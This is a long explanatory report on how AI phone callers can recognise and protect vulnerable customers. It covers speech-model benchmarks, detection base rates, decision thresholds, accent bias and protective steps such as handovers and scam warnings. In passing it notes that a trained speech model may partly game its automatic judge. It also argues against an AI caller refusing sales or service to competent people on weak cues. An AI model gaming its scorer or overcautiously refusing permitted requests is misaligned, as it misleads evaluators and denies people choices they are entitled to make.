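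An operator could misuse a model's ability to guess personal details, such as income, from a person's voice to choose which customers to press for a larger sale. Even where the law permits such guesses, the safest course is to instruct the model not to make them and to test whether it follows that instruction. The model can still respond if the person starts slurring their words.

### The speech grounding gap

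VoxSafeBench mainly tested whether speech-to-speech models act on a person's voice without a separate detector. It used requests that were harmless on paper and changed only the sound. In one, a speaker with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away immediately. The words alone call for an ordinary answer, but the slurring suggests that the person shouldn't be driving.

The researchers tested eight versions of speech models and told each one that the right answer might depend on how the speaker sounded. A reply counted as showing safety awareness only if it mentioned the problem in the voice and either warned the person or declined to help. The researchers also asked the models directly about the same recordings, for instance whether the speech was slurred. The table compares the results for five of the eight versions with those for human listeners.

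| Model | Recognised slurring when asked | Took account of slurring in its reply | Recognised emotion when asked | Took account of emotion in its reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 92.5% | 76.1% | 64.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 90.0% | 40.3% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning version | 81.6% | 25.9% | 48.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 92.8% | 2.7% | 26.7% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 72.4% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 1.3% |
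| Human listeners | 98.0% | – | 91.2% | – |

GPT-4o-Audio recognised slurred speech about as well as Gemini-3-Pro, but the slurring almost never affected its answers. Across all eight versions, safety awareness ranged from 1.4% to 76.1% on slurred speech and never exceeded 20% on emotion.

The researchers then wrote the cue into the transcript, in effect adding a sentence such as "the speaker's words are slurred", and gave the result to three text models. The best one responded safely every time. The rate of safe responses rose from 76.1% with the recording to 92.0% with the written cue for Gemini-3-Pro, and from 25.9% to 62.5% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni. A model can identify a cue when asked about it, and respond properly when the cue is in writing, yet answer as if nothing were wrong when the cue is only in the sound. Wang and colleagues call this the speech grounding gap.

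Another cause of the low emotion scores is that Gemini-3-Pro often did not treat anger as a reason to calm the person down first. Even when the anger was described in writing, it responded safely only 32.0% of the time. An operator can partly address this by giving the model explicit instructions. The emotion test used angry people asking about dangerous tools, such as a freshly sharpened knife, so it doesn't show how the models would treat a crying widow.

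Results could be worse on real calls because the researchers deliberately made the cues obvious. They also used synthetic voices for the slurred speech. When they re-recorded some of the other tests with human speakers, including the one on emotion, the results barely changed, but they did not re-record the slurring test. Newer models may perform better.

The safe response to slurring is also less clear on the telephone than in the test. Slurred speech may come from alcohol, medication, a stroke or a lifelong condition such as cerebral palsy, so the AI caller needs to know how the person normally speaks. A man with cerebral palsy who slurs on every call may be fully able to choose an insurance plan, and an AI caller that refuses to serve him would be discriminating against him. But if a woman who spoke clearly on Monday is slurring on Thursday, a wellness service should get a human on the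 line at once, because she may be having a stroke.

### Getting models to respond to the voice

Models respond better to written cues than to vocal ones, so a speech-to-speech model may also benefit from the kind of notes on sound that engineers can attach to a cascaded system's transcript. A note should describe the sound without suggesting a diagnosis, since "long pauses" may be accurate when "possible dementia" is not. The usefulness of the notes depends on the detector's accuracy, and a wrong note could lead the model to treat a competent person as confused.

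Researchers have also tried to train speech models to use tone directly. *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which people say the same sentence in contrasting ways. For example, someone might mention a new shopping mall near her house happily or angrily, and each would call for a different reply. An automatic judge scored the replies from 1 to 5. A cascade that ignored tone scored 3.18. Most existing speech-to-speech models scored about the same, and the best of them, a version of Gemini, scored 3.55.

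The researchers first trained one model, Kimi-Audio, on examples of suitable replies, which raised its score from 2.35 to 3.96. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several replies to each recording, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. This raised the score to 4.38. The scoring program was trained using the automatic judge, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to produce replies that the judge rates highly, although human raters also found an improvement. The test covered emotion, sarcasm, sex and whether the speaker was a child or an adult, but not confusion or old age.

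*ParaBridge* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that needs no example replies or outside judge. It builds on the observation that Qwen3-Omni does better when its instructions include a reminder to pay attention to the speaker's voice. In training, the model first answers a recording without the reminder. The researchers then run the same model over that answer with the reminder and record which words it would have been most likely to choose at each step. They then adjust the model so that its choices without the reminder move closer to its choices with it.

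Training on 1,000 recordings raised average safety awareness on VoxSafeBench's voice and background-sound tests from 14.6% to 40.3%, compared with 29.0% for the reminder alone. Awareness of emotion rose from zero to 55.6%, but awareness of slurred speech, which matters more for recognising illness, rose only from 8.0% to 14.9%. The training recordings all involved children, either as the speaker or in the background, and the training carried over to some cues much better than to others. The untrained model scored lower in this training study than in VoxSafeBench's own results, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

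The researchers also tested for false alarms, because a model that flagged every speaker would score well on awareness. They kept the words of each request but removed the worrying sound. The trained model raised a false alarm in 3.4% of cases on average, compared with 6.1% for the untrained model with the reminder. For speakers with a neutral tone, the trained model's rate was 7.3%. The researchers did not measure false alarms for slurred speech, so their results don't show how the model would treat someone with a lifelong speech impairment.

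Training a model to respond to voices could also make it treat people differently because of traits such as sex or accent. In another part of VoxSafeBench, two speakers gave identical accounts of themselves in voices that differed in a trait of this kind, and the model had to say which speaker better fitted a description. Even when offered a neutral answer, the models chose it only 14.3% of the time. An operator that adopts a more voice-sensitive model should check that it does not become more suspicious of people with a particular accent.

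The length of a phone call is a further obstacle. When ParaBridge extended the conversations to three turns, the trained model took account of the relevant cue in only 7.9% of its third replies, compared with 4.1% for the untrained model with the reminder. A call about insurance can easily run to thirty turns. If a woman struggles to speak in the first minute, the operator cannot count on the model to allow for it in the tenth, so a separate program should include the written note in the model's input at every turn until the call ends.

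## Deciding when a suspicion is strong enough to act on

Any such note will sometimes be wrong, so the operator has to decide how likely it must be that a person needs protection before the AI caller changes what it does. Cancelling a sale may require a much stronger suspicion than speaking more slowly does.

### Why a good detector is often wrong

A detector's sensitivity is the share of affected people it flags, and its specificity is the share of unaffected people it does not flag. In an invented example, an AI caller makes 10,000 calls, 10% of them to people with a cognitive impairment, and uses a detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. This is better than the average performance of the previous section's dementia detectors on unfamiliar recordings.

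The detector flags 800 of the 1,000 impaired people and misses 200. It also wrongly flags 1,800 of the 9,000 unimpaired people. Only 800 of its 2,600 flags (31%) are correct, because unimpaired people outnumber impaired people nine to one.

The invented 10% is close to the real rate of dementia among older Americans. Columbia University's *One in 10 Older Americans Has Dementia* describes a national study that tested nearly 3,500 people aged 65 and over. Almost 10% had dementia and another 22% had mild cognitive impairment. *Methodological adaptations for applying the Harmonised Cognitive Assessment Protocol diagnostic algorithm* reports lower rates in Northern Ireland, 6.2% and 15.8%. The table applies the same imaginary detector to different call lists.

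| People called, and what the detector looks for | Share affected | Flags per 10,000 calls | Correct flags | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 65–69, dementia | 3% | 2,180 | 11% | 60 |
| Northern Ireland, 65 and over, dementia | 6.2% | 2,372 | 21% | 124 |
| Americans aged 65 and over, dementia | 10% | 2,600 | 31% | 200 |
| Americans aged 65 and over, dementia or mild impairment | 32% | 3,920 | 65% | 640 |
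| Americans aged 90 and over, dementia | 35% | 4,100 | 68% | 700 |

The same detector's flags could therefore be usually right for one operator and usually wrong for another. The row that includes mild impairment is optimistic because mild impairment is harder to detect, so the real sensitivity would probably be lower.

These surveys describe whole populations, which may differ from the people who answer an unknown number and stay on the line. An operator can't determine from customer files how many of those people are impaired. The Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* cites an estimate that only 8% of older Americans with mild impairment have a diagnosis.

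### How cues add up

A cue's likelihood ratio measures how much more common the cue is among affected people than among everyone else. If 40% of impaired people ask the same question twice during a call and 10% of other people do, the ratio is 4. (These numbers are also invented.)

An AI caller can update a probability by turning it into odds and multiplying by the ratio. A 10% chance of impairment is odds of 1 to 9. After one cue with a ratio of 4, the odds are 4 to 9, or 31%. A second, independent cue of the same strength makes them 16 to 9, or 64%. If the person then explains the offer correctly in her own words, and people without an impairment are four times as likely to do so, the probability drops back to 31%.

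Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the cues are independent, meaning that showing one cue doesn't make another more likely among either impaired or unimpaired people. Cues often share a cause. A man whose hearing-aid battery is dying may repeat a question, lose track of the conversation and give an answer that doesn't fit, but these count as one piece of evidence because they all result from his not hearing well.

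A medical expert made the same mistake in the British murder case against Sally Clark, putting the chance of two cot deaths in her family at one in 73 million by squaring the chance of one. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) called this "in general, statistically invalid". Law Gazette's *Odds boost for Clark* explains that squaring would work only if such deaths arose independently within families. A shared genetic or environmental cause could make a second death much more likely. An appeal court quashed Clark's conviction in 2003.

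Figures in *The utility of simple questions to evaluate cognitive impairment* (Daté, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2020) show how much cues can overlap. The researchers asked patients at a Tokyo memory clinic to name a recent news story and to describe a pastime. Failing to name any news was 2.9 times as common among patients with Alzheimer's disease as among the others, and failing to describe a pastime was 2.3 times as common. Multiplying these ratios gives 6.8, but failing both questions was actually only 3.3 times as common.

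If a person had a 10% chance of impairment, failing the news question would raise it to 24%. Failing the second question as well would raise it only to 27%, compared with 43% if the two failures were independent. The exact ratios are uncertain because only 17 patients failed both questions, and the data come from a clinic rather than phone calls.

*Honey authenticity*, a paper on how laboratories should report tests for fake honey, takes the cautious approach of counting only one of two findings when they are probably correlated. An AI caller could similarly group its cues by likely cause, such as memory or hearing, and count only the strongest in each group. Once the operator has enough calls where it knows whether the person was vulnerable, it can measure directly how well combinations of cues indicate vulnerability. It should use its own calls for this, since Lu and colleagues found that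 a cue can point to vulnerability in one setting and away from it in another.

### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the person is impaired. Let F be the cost of acting needlessly and M the cost of failing to act for someone who needed it. If the AI caller acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because it is wrong only if the person is unimpaired. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. Acting is better when (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M, which rearranges to:

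**p > F / (F + M)**

If the harm from needless action (F) is 1 and the harm from failing to act when needed (M) is 9, the AI caller should act when the probability that its suspicion is correct exceeds 10%. If F is only 0.1, the threshold falls to about 1%. The units don't matter, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M.

Doctors use the same reasoning. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would perform at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. He would therefore order a biopsy when the risk of such a cancer is at least 10%, which treats missing one as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. An operator can find its own ratio by deciding how many competent customers it would inconvenience to protect one confused customer.

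F should include only the harm a needless pause does to the person called. If that harm is 1 and the operator adds 8 for its lost commission, the threshold rises from 10% to 50%, and the AI caller will keep selling to people who are quite likely to be confused.

The next table shows the total harm from errors in the 10,000 invented calls, with M fixed at 9. In the last column, the AI caller acts only when two independent, equally accurate detectors both flag the person.

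| Cost of acting needlessly (F) | Act for nobody | Act for everyone | Act on one flag | Act only on two flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, such as using shorter sentences | 9,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 3,276 |
| 1, such as delaying a sale by a day | 9,000 | 9,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 9, such as refusing a sale outright | 9,000 | 81,000 | 18,000 | 6,480 |

The AI caller should use short sentences on every call, whether or not the detector flags the person, because even unflagged people have a 2.7% chance of being impaired, which is above the 1% threshold for using them. Delaying a sale only when the detector flags someone is much better than treating everyone alike. Refusing a sale on a single flag does more harm than doing nothing, because it would turn away 1,800 competent people. A refusal needs two independent cues or a human's judgement.

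The formula assumes that acting averts the whole harm. If a step prevents only half of it, M must be halved, which raises the threshold from 10% to 18%. If the step prevents none of it, no probability is high enough. Flagging someone as vulnerable therefore doesn't protect them unless it changes the call. This is a weakness in current practice. Tuahene (2026), in *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers*, reports that when the FCA asked firms how they adapted products for vulnerable customers, many described how they identified those customers.

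The formula also leaves out any harm that acting does to an impaired person. A refusal harms an impaired person who understands the offer and wants it, so restrictive steps need a higher threshold than the formula gives.

A threshold is only useful if the detector's scores are accurate probabilities. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every score by ten would leave a detector's AUC unchanged, yet a patient with a 40% risk would be told it was 4%. Detectors trained on clinic recordings are likely to overstate the risk instead, because about half of the people in those recordings are impaired. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 in the clinic, but on a call list where one person in ten is impaired, the odds are only 4 to 9, or 31%. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains how to correct for such a difference in prevalence by moving the threshold.

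When a suspicion is moderate, an AI caller can ask a question before deciding whether to act or carry on. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets out a similar approach for doctors, with two thresholds and further testing between them. The caller might ask whether Tuesday or Thursday would suit better, which takes the person a few seconds to answer and may settle the matter.

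### Protecting everyone or detecting individuals

European consumer law has traditionally judged sales practices by their effect on an "average consumer" or on a "vulnerable consumer", defined by traits such as age or infirmity, as a post on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs explains. In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2021), Helberger, Sax and colleagues reject this division for digital markets and describe vulnerability there as a universal state. According to the blog Transformative Private Law, they have proposed a legal presumption that all consumers are vulnerable online.

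The best argument for protecting everyone on telephone calls is that detection misses so many people. Only four in ten vulnerable customers say they have told their financial provider about their needs, according to *FCA* (2025), a summary of the regulator's research by the law firm CMS. Others don't know they have anything to tell. When Daté and colleagues asked patients whether daily life had become more difficult, 42 of the 48 with Alzheimer's disease said it had not. A protection that applies on every call reaches these people without labelling them or recording anything about their health. It also doesn't depend on a sales operator's willingness to look for customers it would then have to stop selling to.

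The best argument for detecting vulnerable individuals is that the most useful help is too scarce or too restrictive to give to everyone. An operator cannot put a trained human on all 10,000 calls, and treating everyone as vulnerable would not help it decide who should get the one colleague who is free. A rule strict enough to protect Joan from every unsuitable sale would also stop competent people from buying what they want. Some signs of danger, such as a possible reference to suicide, need a response to that particular person. Texas McCombs' *AI Can Boost Service for Vulnerable Customers* says that human agents often don't realise they are dealing with a vulnerable person, and that software could analyse the conversation live and suggest simpler explanations.

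Much of this dispute is resolved once the two sides specify which protection they mean. Clear language and freedom from pressure place almost no burden on competent people, so everyone should get them, while handovers and refusals require some evidence about the individual. The FCA expects firms to provide both kinds of protection. Its *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* asks them to encourage disclosure and to design products around vulnerable customers' needs, but most of the firms the FCA engaged with could not show that they had designed their products this way.

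The disagreement is about moderately burdensome protections, such as a day's delay before a sale takes effect. With the numbers above, a detector that guessed at random would do no better than delaying every sale. An operator that has not tested its detector on its own calls therefore has no good reason to prefer it to delaying every sale, which at least treats all customers the same.

### Errors that fall unevenly

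An overall error rate can hide much higher rates for some groups. Suppose the invented detector's specificity drops from 80% to 60% for people with a particular accent. A competent person with that accent has a 40% chance of a false alarm instead of 20%, and only 18% of the flags in that group are correct.

Speech recognition is a likely source of such differences. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites research showing that systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft all made more errors with African American speakers than with white speakers. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested two models that turn speech into phonetic symbols. On one set of recordings, both made more errors with Latino and Asian speakers than with speakers from nearly every region of the United States.

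The gaps are larger for people with dysarthria, a group of disorders that make speech slurred or weak by impairing the nerves and muscles that produce it. Speech recognisers often get more than 30% of words wrong when the condition is moderate and more than 60% when it is severe, according to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025). A detector that uses those transcripts therefore has little reliable evidence of what the person said.

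An operator cannot safely guess which groups' speech a recogniser will handle badly. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) tested a recogniser on young British men and found that it did better with speakers of Punjabi English than with speakers of Anglo English, though there were only four Anglo English speakers. The researchers attributed the recogniser's errors with one man largely to his Bradford accent, including the way he shortened "the", and its errors with two others to a combination of individual speech habits.

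Test recordings can also hide the problem. Wang and colleagues discarded synthetic clips that a recogniser could not transcribe accurately when they built VoxSafeBench. This removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for varieties of Chinese. Such filtering makes a test cleaner, but it removes some of the speech that a real system is most likely to fail on.

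Even if a detector had the same sensitivity and specificity for every group, its flags would be correct more often for some groups than others. Columbia University reports dementia in 15% of older Black Americans and 9% of older white Americans, and links the difference to social inequalities. With the 80% detector, 41% of flags on Black customers would be correct, compared with 28% on white customers. It would be wrong to set a lower threshold for Black customers in response, as competent people would then face more obstacles because of their race.

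Age is a harder problem, because dementia is more than ten times as common at 90 as at 65. An operator could reasonably use age to decide which call lists need the most careful script. But if it refuses to sell to people because they are 90, it will turn away the roughly two in three who do not have dementia.

Universal protections avoid most of these problems, because every customer receives them whatever her accent. For steps with more serious consequences, the operator should compare false alarms and misses across accents, languages and disabilities before it relies on a detector. If the detector does much worse for one group, a human should listen to a customer from that group before the operator refuses her anything.

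## Changing what the AI caller says and does

Once an AI caller suspects that someone is vulnerable, its response can range from waiting a little longer for an answer to getting emergency help. The table lists eight protective steps from lightest to heaviest. The caller does not have to take them in order. If a woman says she has taken an overdose, for example, she needs emergency help immediately.

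| Step | When to take it | What it costs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait longer and speak more slowly | On every call, and more so after a slow answer | A few seconds per reply | She thinks the line is dead |
| Ask one question at a time | On every call | A longer call | She feels interrogated |
| Repeat who is calling and why | She asks, seems lost or is about to decide something | About ten seconds | It irritates someone who heard it the first time |
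| Drop the sales goal | She seems confused, distressed, newly bereaved or under pressure | Probably the sale | The model drifts back to the offer |
| Refuse payment or consent on this call | She cannot explain the offer after hearing it twice, or someone is prompting her | A delay | A competent person goes without something she wanted |
| Send the details and wait for her to confirm | She is interested, but her understanding is in doubt | Postage and some lost sales | She forgets, or someone else opens the letter |
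| Hand the call to a trained human | She asks, may be in danger, or disputes a refusal | Staff time | Nobody picks up, or she has to start again |
| Get emergency help | A life is in immediate danger | An ambulance or police at her door | The visit frightens her, or goes to the wrong address |

### Waiting without seeming to hang up

Voice assistants often interrupt people with dementia because they mistake a pause for the end of a turn. Addlesee and Eshghi (2024) note in *You have interrupted me again!* that pauses within a turn are on average longer than the gaps between speakers, and that people with dementia pause longer and more often than others. Many pauses come just before a name, while the speaker searches for it. An interruption then may make the speaker lose the word altogether.

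Waiting longer prevents some interruptions but delays every reply. Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, measured this trade-off on video calls between six Turkish speakers. A system that relied on silence alone had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to interrupt no more than one pause in ten. Adding a language model that judged whether the speaker had finished saved only about a tenth of a second. People with dementia would probably need a longer wait. Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, describe ARC, a voice assistant for older adults that waits through three seconds of silence. They chose this length to allow for slower speech but did not compare it with other waits.

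A long silence can also confuse people. Human speakers usually leave a gap of about a fifth of a second before replying, according to *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents. The fastest systems it tested took about a second, and most cascaded systems took two to five. Someone who hears nothing for five seconds may say "Hello?", and the AI caller may reply to that word instead of to their answer. The AI caller can reduce this problem by saying "take your time" before a difficult question and by waiting less after a yes-or-no question.

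If the person stops mid-sentence, the caller should ask for the missing words rather than guess them. Addlesee and Eshghi tested both approaches on questions with the final name or phrase cut off, such as "Who wrote". Their system answered 46.4% of the complete questions correctly. When it received the missing words as a follow-up, it answered 45.6% correctly, but when a language model guessed them, it answered at most 15.5%. One model completed "Who wrote" with *The Great Gatsby* when the original question was about Harry Potter. Newer models would guess better, but the unfinished question still doesn't show which book the person has in mind.

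The experiment used artificially shortened questions, and the follow-up always contained the right words. A real person who has lost a word may still not find it when asked. But a wrong guess is especially risky on a sales call, because someone who agrees with everything may say yes to "You'd like the full plan?" and buy a plan they didn't ask for. Asking "You'd like the…?" lets them finish the sentence themselves.

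### Speaking clearly without talking down

When people slow down for an older listener, they often also start talking as if to a child. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) reviews research on this way of talking, which typically combines slow speech and short sentences with a high, sing-song voice, endearments, and "we" in place of "you". Shorter, simpler sentences can make instructions easier for older people to follow, and repetition and a slower pace can also improve understanding. But exaggerated intonation makes speech harder for some of them to follow and contributes most to the impression that the speaker is treating them like a child.

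Elderspeak can also upset people with dementia. García cites research in which it doubled their likelihood of resisting care, though carers may also use it more with people who are already upset.

An AI caller that says "Shall we just pop our name on the form, dear?" shows three of these habits at once, and "just" makes a contract sound trivial. "Would you like me to post you the form?" is as short and treats the person as an adult. An operator can slow a synthetic voice without making it higher or more sing-song, whereas a human speaker tends to change all three together. The software should also split long replies before turning them into speech, because *AI-Care* (Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an assistant for people with dementia, found that longer passages came out rushed.

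The right adjustments depend on the listener. Healthy older people tend to know more words than younger people but process them more slowly, so the AI caller should speak more slowly but keep using ordinary adult vocabulary. Someone with dementia may need a slower pace and simpler words. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (Rahman, Nasri and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which older people's preferences ranged from formal to informal and from polite to direct, though they rejected being patronised. The caller can ask "Am I going too fast?" and adjust to the answer.

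### Getting more than "fine, thank you"

Clear questions don't help much if the person barely answers. Yesil (2026), in *AI health calls fail when conversations stay rigid*, summarises a study of 2024 transcripts from two public wellness services in Seoul, one using a language model and the other a fixed script. The researchers divided users into a more talkative group, who averaged 1.36 eojeol per turn, and a quieter group, who averaged 0.50. An eojeol is the text between two spaces in written Korean. After the researchers adjusted for how much each group said, the talkative group used words for pain, anxiety and resignation 2.7 to 3.4 times as often as the quieter group. Both groups expressed polite thanks at about the same rate.

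Yesil concludes that short answers hide distress and that rigid scripts suppress signs of it. Both groups expressed thanks at the same rate, which shows that politeness is poor evidence of well-being. But some people in the quieter group may have said less about pain because they had less of it. Users of the language-model service were more likely to be talkative, but the researchers observed two existing services rather than assigning people at random, so other differences between the users could explain this.

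An operator should not count a completed call as proof that someone is well. If the person says "I'm fine, thank you", the AI caller can ask something that needs a fuller answer, such as what they had for lunch. If they never say more than a few words, a human should ring them occasionally.

The effect of these calls on people's lives is less clear. ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* describes a randomised trial that compares usual care plus two AI calls a week with usual care alone over 12 weeks. *Wellness Calls for Older Adults Using Cloned Familiar Voices* (Noufi and Ravi, 2026) reports no significant change in loneliness in a small pilot without a control group, and some participants were uneasy about whose voice it was. Cloning a relative's voice is a particularly bad idea for someone with dementia, because hearing a relative would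 make it harder for them to understand that the caller is a computer.

### Stopping the sale

An AI caller can drop its sales goal and stop trying to persuade the person, who can still ask to buy. It can also refuse to take payment or consent during the call, even if the person asks to complete the purchase. This refusal only delays the purchase, so it requires less evidence than turning the person away for good.

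The operator has to replace the sales goal, or the model may steer the vulnerable person back to the offer. The new goal could be to make sure they know who rang, tell them that they have not agreed to anything, and end the call politely. The AI caller should refuse to accept any new commitment, including permission for further sales calls, because a confused "yes" to more calls exposes the person to the same problem later.

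When an AI caller is selling insurance to someone who may be vulnerable, sending her the details by letter gives her time to think and to show them to someone she trusts. The letter should say that nothing will happen unless she confirms. Consumers in Britain and the EU can usually cancel a purchase made by phone within 14 days, but the US federal three-day cooling-off rule does not cover sales made entirely by phone. A right to cancel is little use to someone who has forgotten she bought anything. If the purchase needs her confirmation and she forgets, she won't have the insurance, but she won't be charged for it.

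This approach will lose sales to competent people who meant to reply but didn't. The letter may also reach a relative who controls her money, so the caller should ask where she would like the details sent. The operator should ring her if the confirmation is in someone else's handwriting or comes from an unfamiliar email address.

### Handing the call to a human

A handover is the most useful step in many difficult calls, but it takes a lot of staff time. In the previous section's invented example of 10,000 calls, one detector flagged 2,600, and handing over each of these for ten minutes would take 433 hours. Requiring flags from two independent detectors would reduce this to 1,000 calls and 167 hours, but the number of impaired people who get no handover would rise from 200 to 360. Operators therefore need to reserve handovers for danger, disputes and requests for a human, and use lighter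 steps for most other suspicions.

In a good handover, the AI caller stays on the line until a human colleague is speaking. It first asks the person's permission, unless there is an emergency, and explains who will take over. It sends the colleague a short note with the person's name, the reason for the call, anything already agreed, and the person's own words where they matter. The note should describe behaviour, such as "asked who was calling three times", without giving a diagnosis. The colleague then says what they already know, so that the person doesn't have to repeat it.

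Even a smooth transfer can lose the person's trust. CSA's *Customers who are thinking about suicide*, written for debt collectors, warns that people often disclose suicidal thoughts because they trust a particular person, and that such trust "isn't as easily transferred as a call". It therefore suggests that frontline staff learn to handle these conversations. An AI caller also needs basic competence in them, since it may have to keep talking to a distressed person for several minutes until a colleague is free.

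The operator should place calls only when a trained human is available. If a transfer still fails, the AI caller should tell the customer and offer a call back at a specific time. It can also invite her to ring the number printed on her bill, since she can't tell whether the next person who calls really works for the company.

Some people hang up before anyone can take over, so the system also needs a way to alert staff after the call. ICT&health reports that Talking Buddy got help this way to Chung Yun-hee, who ended the conversation after a few words. Asia Business Daily reports that in Seoul's weekly check-in service, district staff can follow up with the household directly. A water company's sales line has no social workers to send, so the company needs to arrange in advance whom its staff will contact.

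### Confusion and bereavement

The AI caller should give a confused person fewer decisions to make and answer a repeated question in the same plain words each time, without adding "as I said". Software is good at this, and Addlesee and Eshghi cite carers who found it helpful when an assistant patiently repeated the same weather forecast. The caller should end by telling her that she has not agreed to anything and doesn't need to do anything, because she may otherwise worry all evening that she has left something undone. If the matter is necessary, such as a meter inspection, a human can ring at the time of day when she usually copes best.

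A bereaved person may be able to make decisions and may want to finish the task. If a widower rings to put the water bill in his own name, ending the call to spare his feelings means he will have to explain his wife's death again when he calls back. The AI should briefly offer sympathy, then ask whether he would like to continue, speak to a person or leave it for another day. If he chooses to continue, it should change the name on the bill without mentioning his loss again or trying to sell him anything.

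### Distress and talk of suicide

When someone is crying or struggling to speak, the AI caller should set aside the reason for the call and give them time. It can ask whether they would like to talk to someone, carry on or end the call. Constant reassurance leaves them no room to answer, and "calm down" sounds like a complaint.

Once the AI caller has asked directly about a possible reference to suicide, it should stay on the subject. Money and Mental Health's *Banks' role in suicide prevention* (2026) describes how much courage customers need to tell a bank about suicidal thoughts, so a scripted change of subject may stop them trying again. The caller should suspend any time limit on the call, stay on the line while it fetches a colleague, and give a crisis number in case the connection drops. In Britain that could be Samaritans on 116 123, and in the United States, 988.

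Crisis lines disagree about whether to send emergency services without the person's consent. 988 Lifeline (2024), the US crisis line, expects its counsellors to contact emergency services only when harm is imminent or already under way and the counsellor and the person cannot agree on a less invasive plan. 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy Supplemental Guide* (2024) tells staff to document their attempts to agree on such a plan first. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to all interventions without consent.

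Sending police to someone who only wanted to talk may frighten her and teach her to stay silent next time. But someone who has taken an overdose may lose consciousness before she agrees to accept help. A trained human should therefore decide whether to call emergency services without the person's consent, with one exception. If the AI caller cannot reach a human colleague within about a minute and the person says that a suicide attempt is under way, the system should trigger an emergency call.

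Nightline Association's *Suicide Calls* describes helplines that ask for consent before contacting emergency services, or at least tell the person that they are doing so. Some explain early in the call that they may break confidentiality if she is at immediate risk and gives her location, so that she can choose whether to reveal it. A water company already has her address and can send help without asking for it. The AI caller should therefore tell her what the company may do before it asks for details. It should also check where she is, because she may no longer be at the address on the account.

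### A controlling relative or a scam in progress

When the AI caller hears someone else prompting the person it is speaking to, it should ask her whether she wants the help and keep addressing its questions to her. If she wants the help and gives her own answers, the call can continue. If the other speaker answers for her or she seems afraid to disagree, the AI caller should stop any transaction.

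If a call suggests that a woman's son is abusing her, the AI caller should not mention abuse aloud, because he may be listening on the loudspeaker. Open questions are usually best for a confused person, but here a question that she can safely answer with "yes" or "no" is better, such as "Would another time be easier?" A trained colleague can decide how to contact her safely. A letter saying that the company suspects her son could put her in danger.

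A scam under way needs a faster response. Warning signs include someone else waiting on another phone, an instruction to keep a payment secret, and a request for a security code or remote access to a computer. The AI caller should advise the person not to send money or share codes, to end the other conversation, and to ring their bank on the number printed on their card. If the other caller really was from the bank, the person loses only a few minutes by hanging up. In Britain, people can also dial 159, which connects them to most major banks.

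A stranger ringing to warn about fraud sounds exactly like a common fraud, so the AI caller should never ask for the person's bank details, offer to move their money or tell them to trust it. The criminal may also have told them to expect a warning and ignore it. Arguing at length is unlikely to help, so the caller should give the advice once or twice and then bring in a colleague.

### One call, six decisions

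Suppose Fairmead Water's AI caller rings Margaret, who is 81, about the pipe insurance that is free for three months and then costs £9 a month. She has already heard that the caller is a computer.

| What Margaret says | Poor reply | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I had a man round about the… the…" | "So, are you interested in the plan?" | After a wait: "About the…?" |
| "Who is this again?", for the second time | "As I said, it's about your pipes." | "I'm a computer, calling from Fairmead Water. It's about insurance for your pipes." |
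| "Yes, lovely", after the offer | "Great, I'll set that up." | "I want to be sure I explained it properly. What would you pay after three months?" |
| "Nothing, dear, it's free." | "That's right, it's free to start." | "It's free for three months. Then it's nine pounds a month. What would you pay in month four?" |
| "I don't know. I'll fetch my card." | "Perfect, I'll wait." | "You don't need your card. I can't take payment today. Shall I post you the details?" |
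| "The man from the bank wants my card as well. He's on my mobile." | "I'll be quick, then." | "Please don't give him the number. Hang up on him. May I put a colleague on this call now?" |

None of Margaret's first three remarks proves much. The better replies hardly inconvenience her if she is competent, and they give her a chance to show it. If she had answered "nine pounds" to either question about the price, the caller could have carried on, while taking the repeated question into account.

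She has just shown, after two explanations, that she doesn't know the price, even though her offer to fetch a card looks like a clear decision to buy. Of the poor replies in the first four rows, "it's free to start" is the most harmful, because it is true and confirms her mistake.

After the last remark, the insurance no longer matters, and the AI caller's only task is to get Margaret off the mobile and talking to a human. If she refuses the handover, the caller should repeat the advice once, and a colleague should ring her immediately afterwards.

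### When the person wants to go on

Protective measures can take away choices that people are entitled to make. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. It also bars treating a person as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise, or before all practicable steps to help them decide have failed. Those steps include waiting longer and explaining more clearly, so an AI caller should try both before refusing to act on a person's decision.

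Suppose Arthur, who is 84 and very deaf, asks three times who is calling. He then explains the price correctly and says he wants the insurance because a pipe burst last winter. The AI caller should sell it to him. The decision is his, even if his daughter thinks the policy is poor value. Making him wait a day or find a relative to approve it would penalise him for being deaf.

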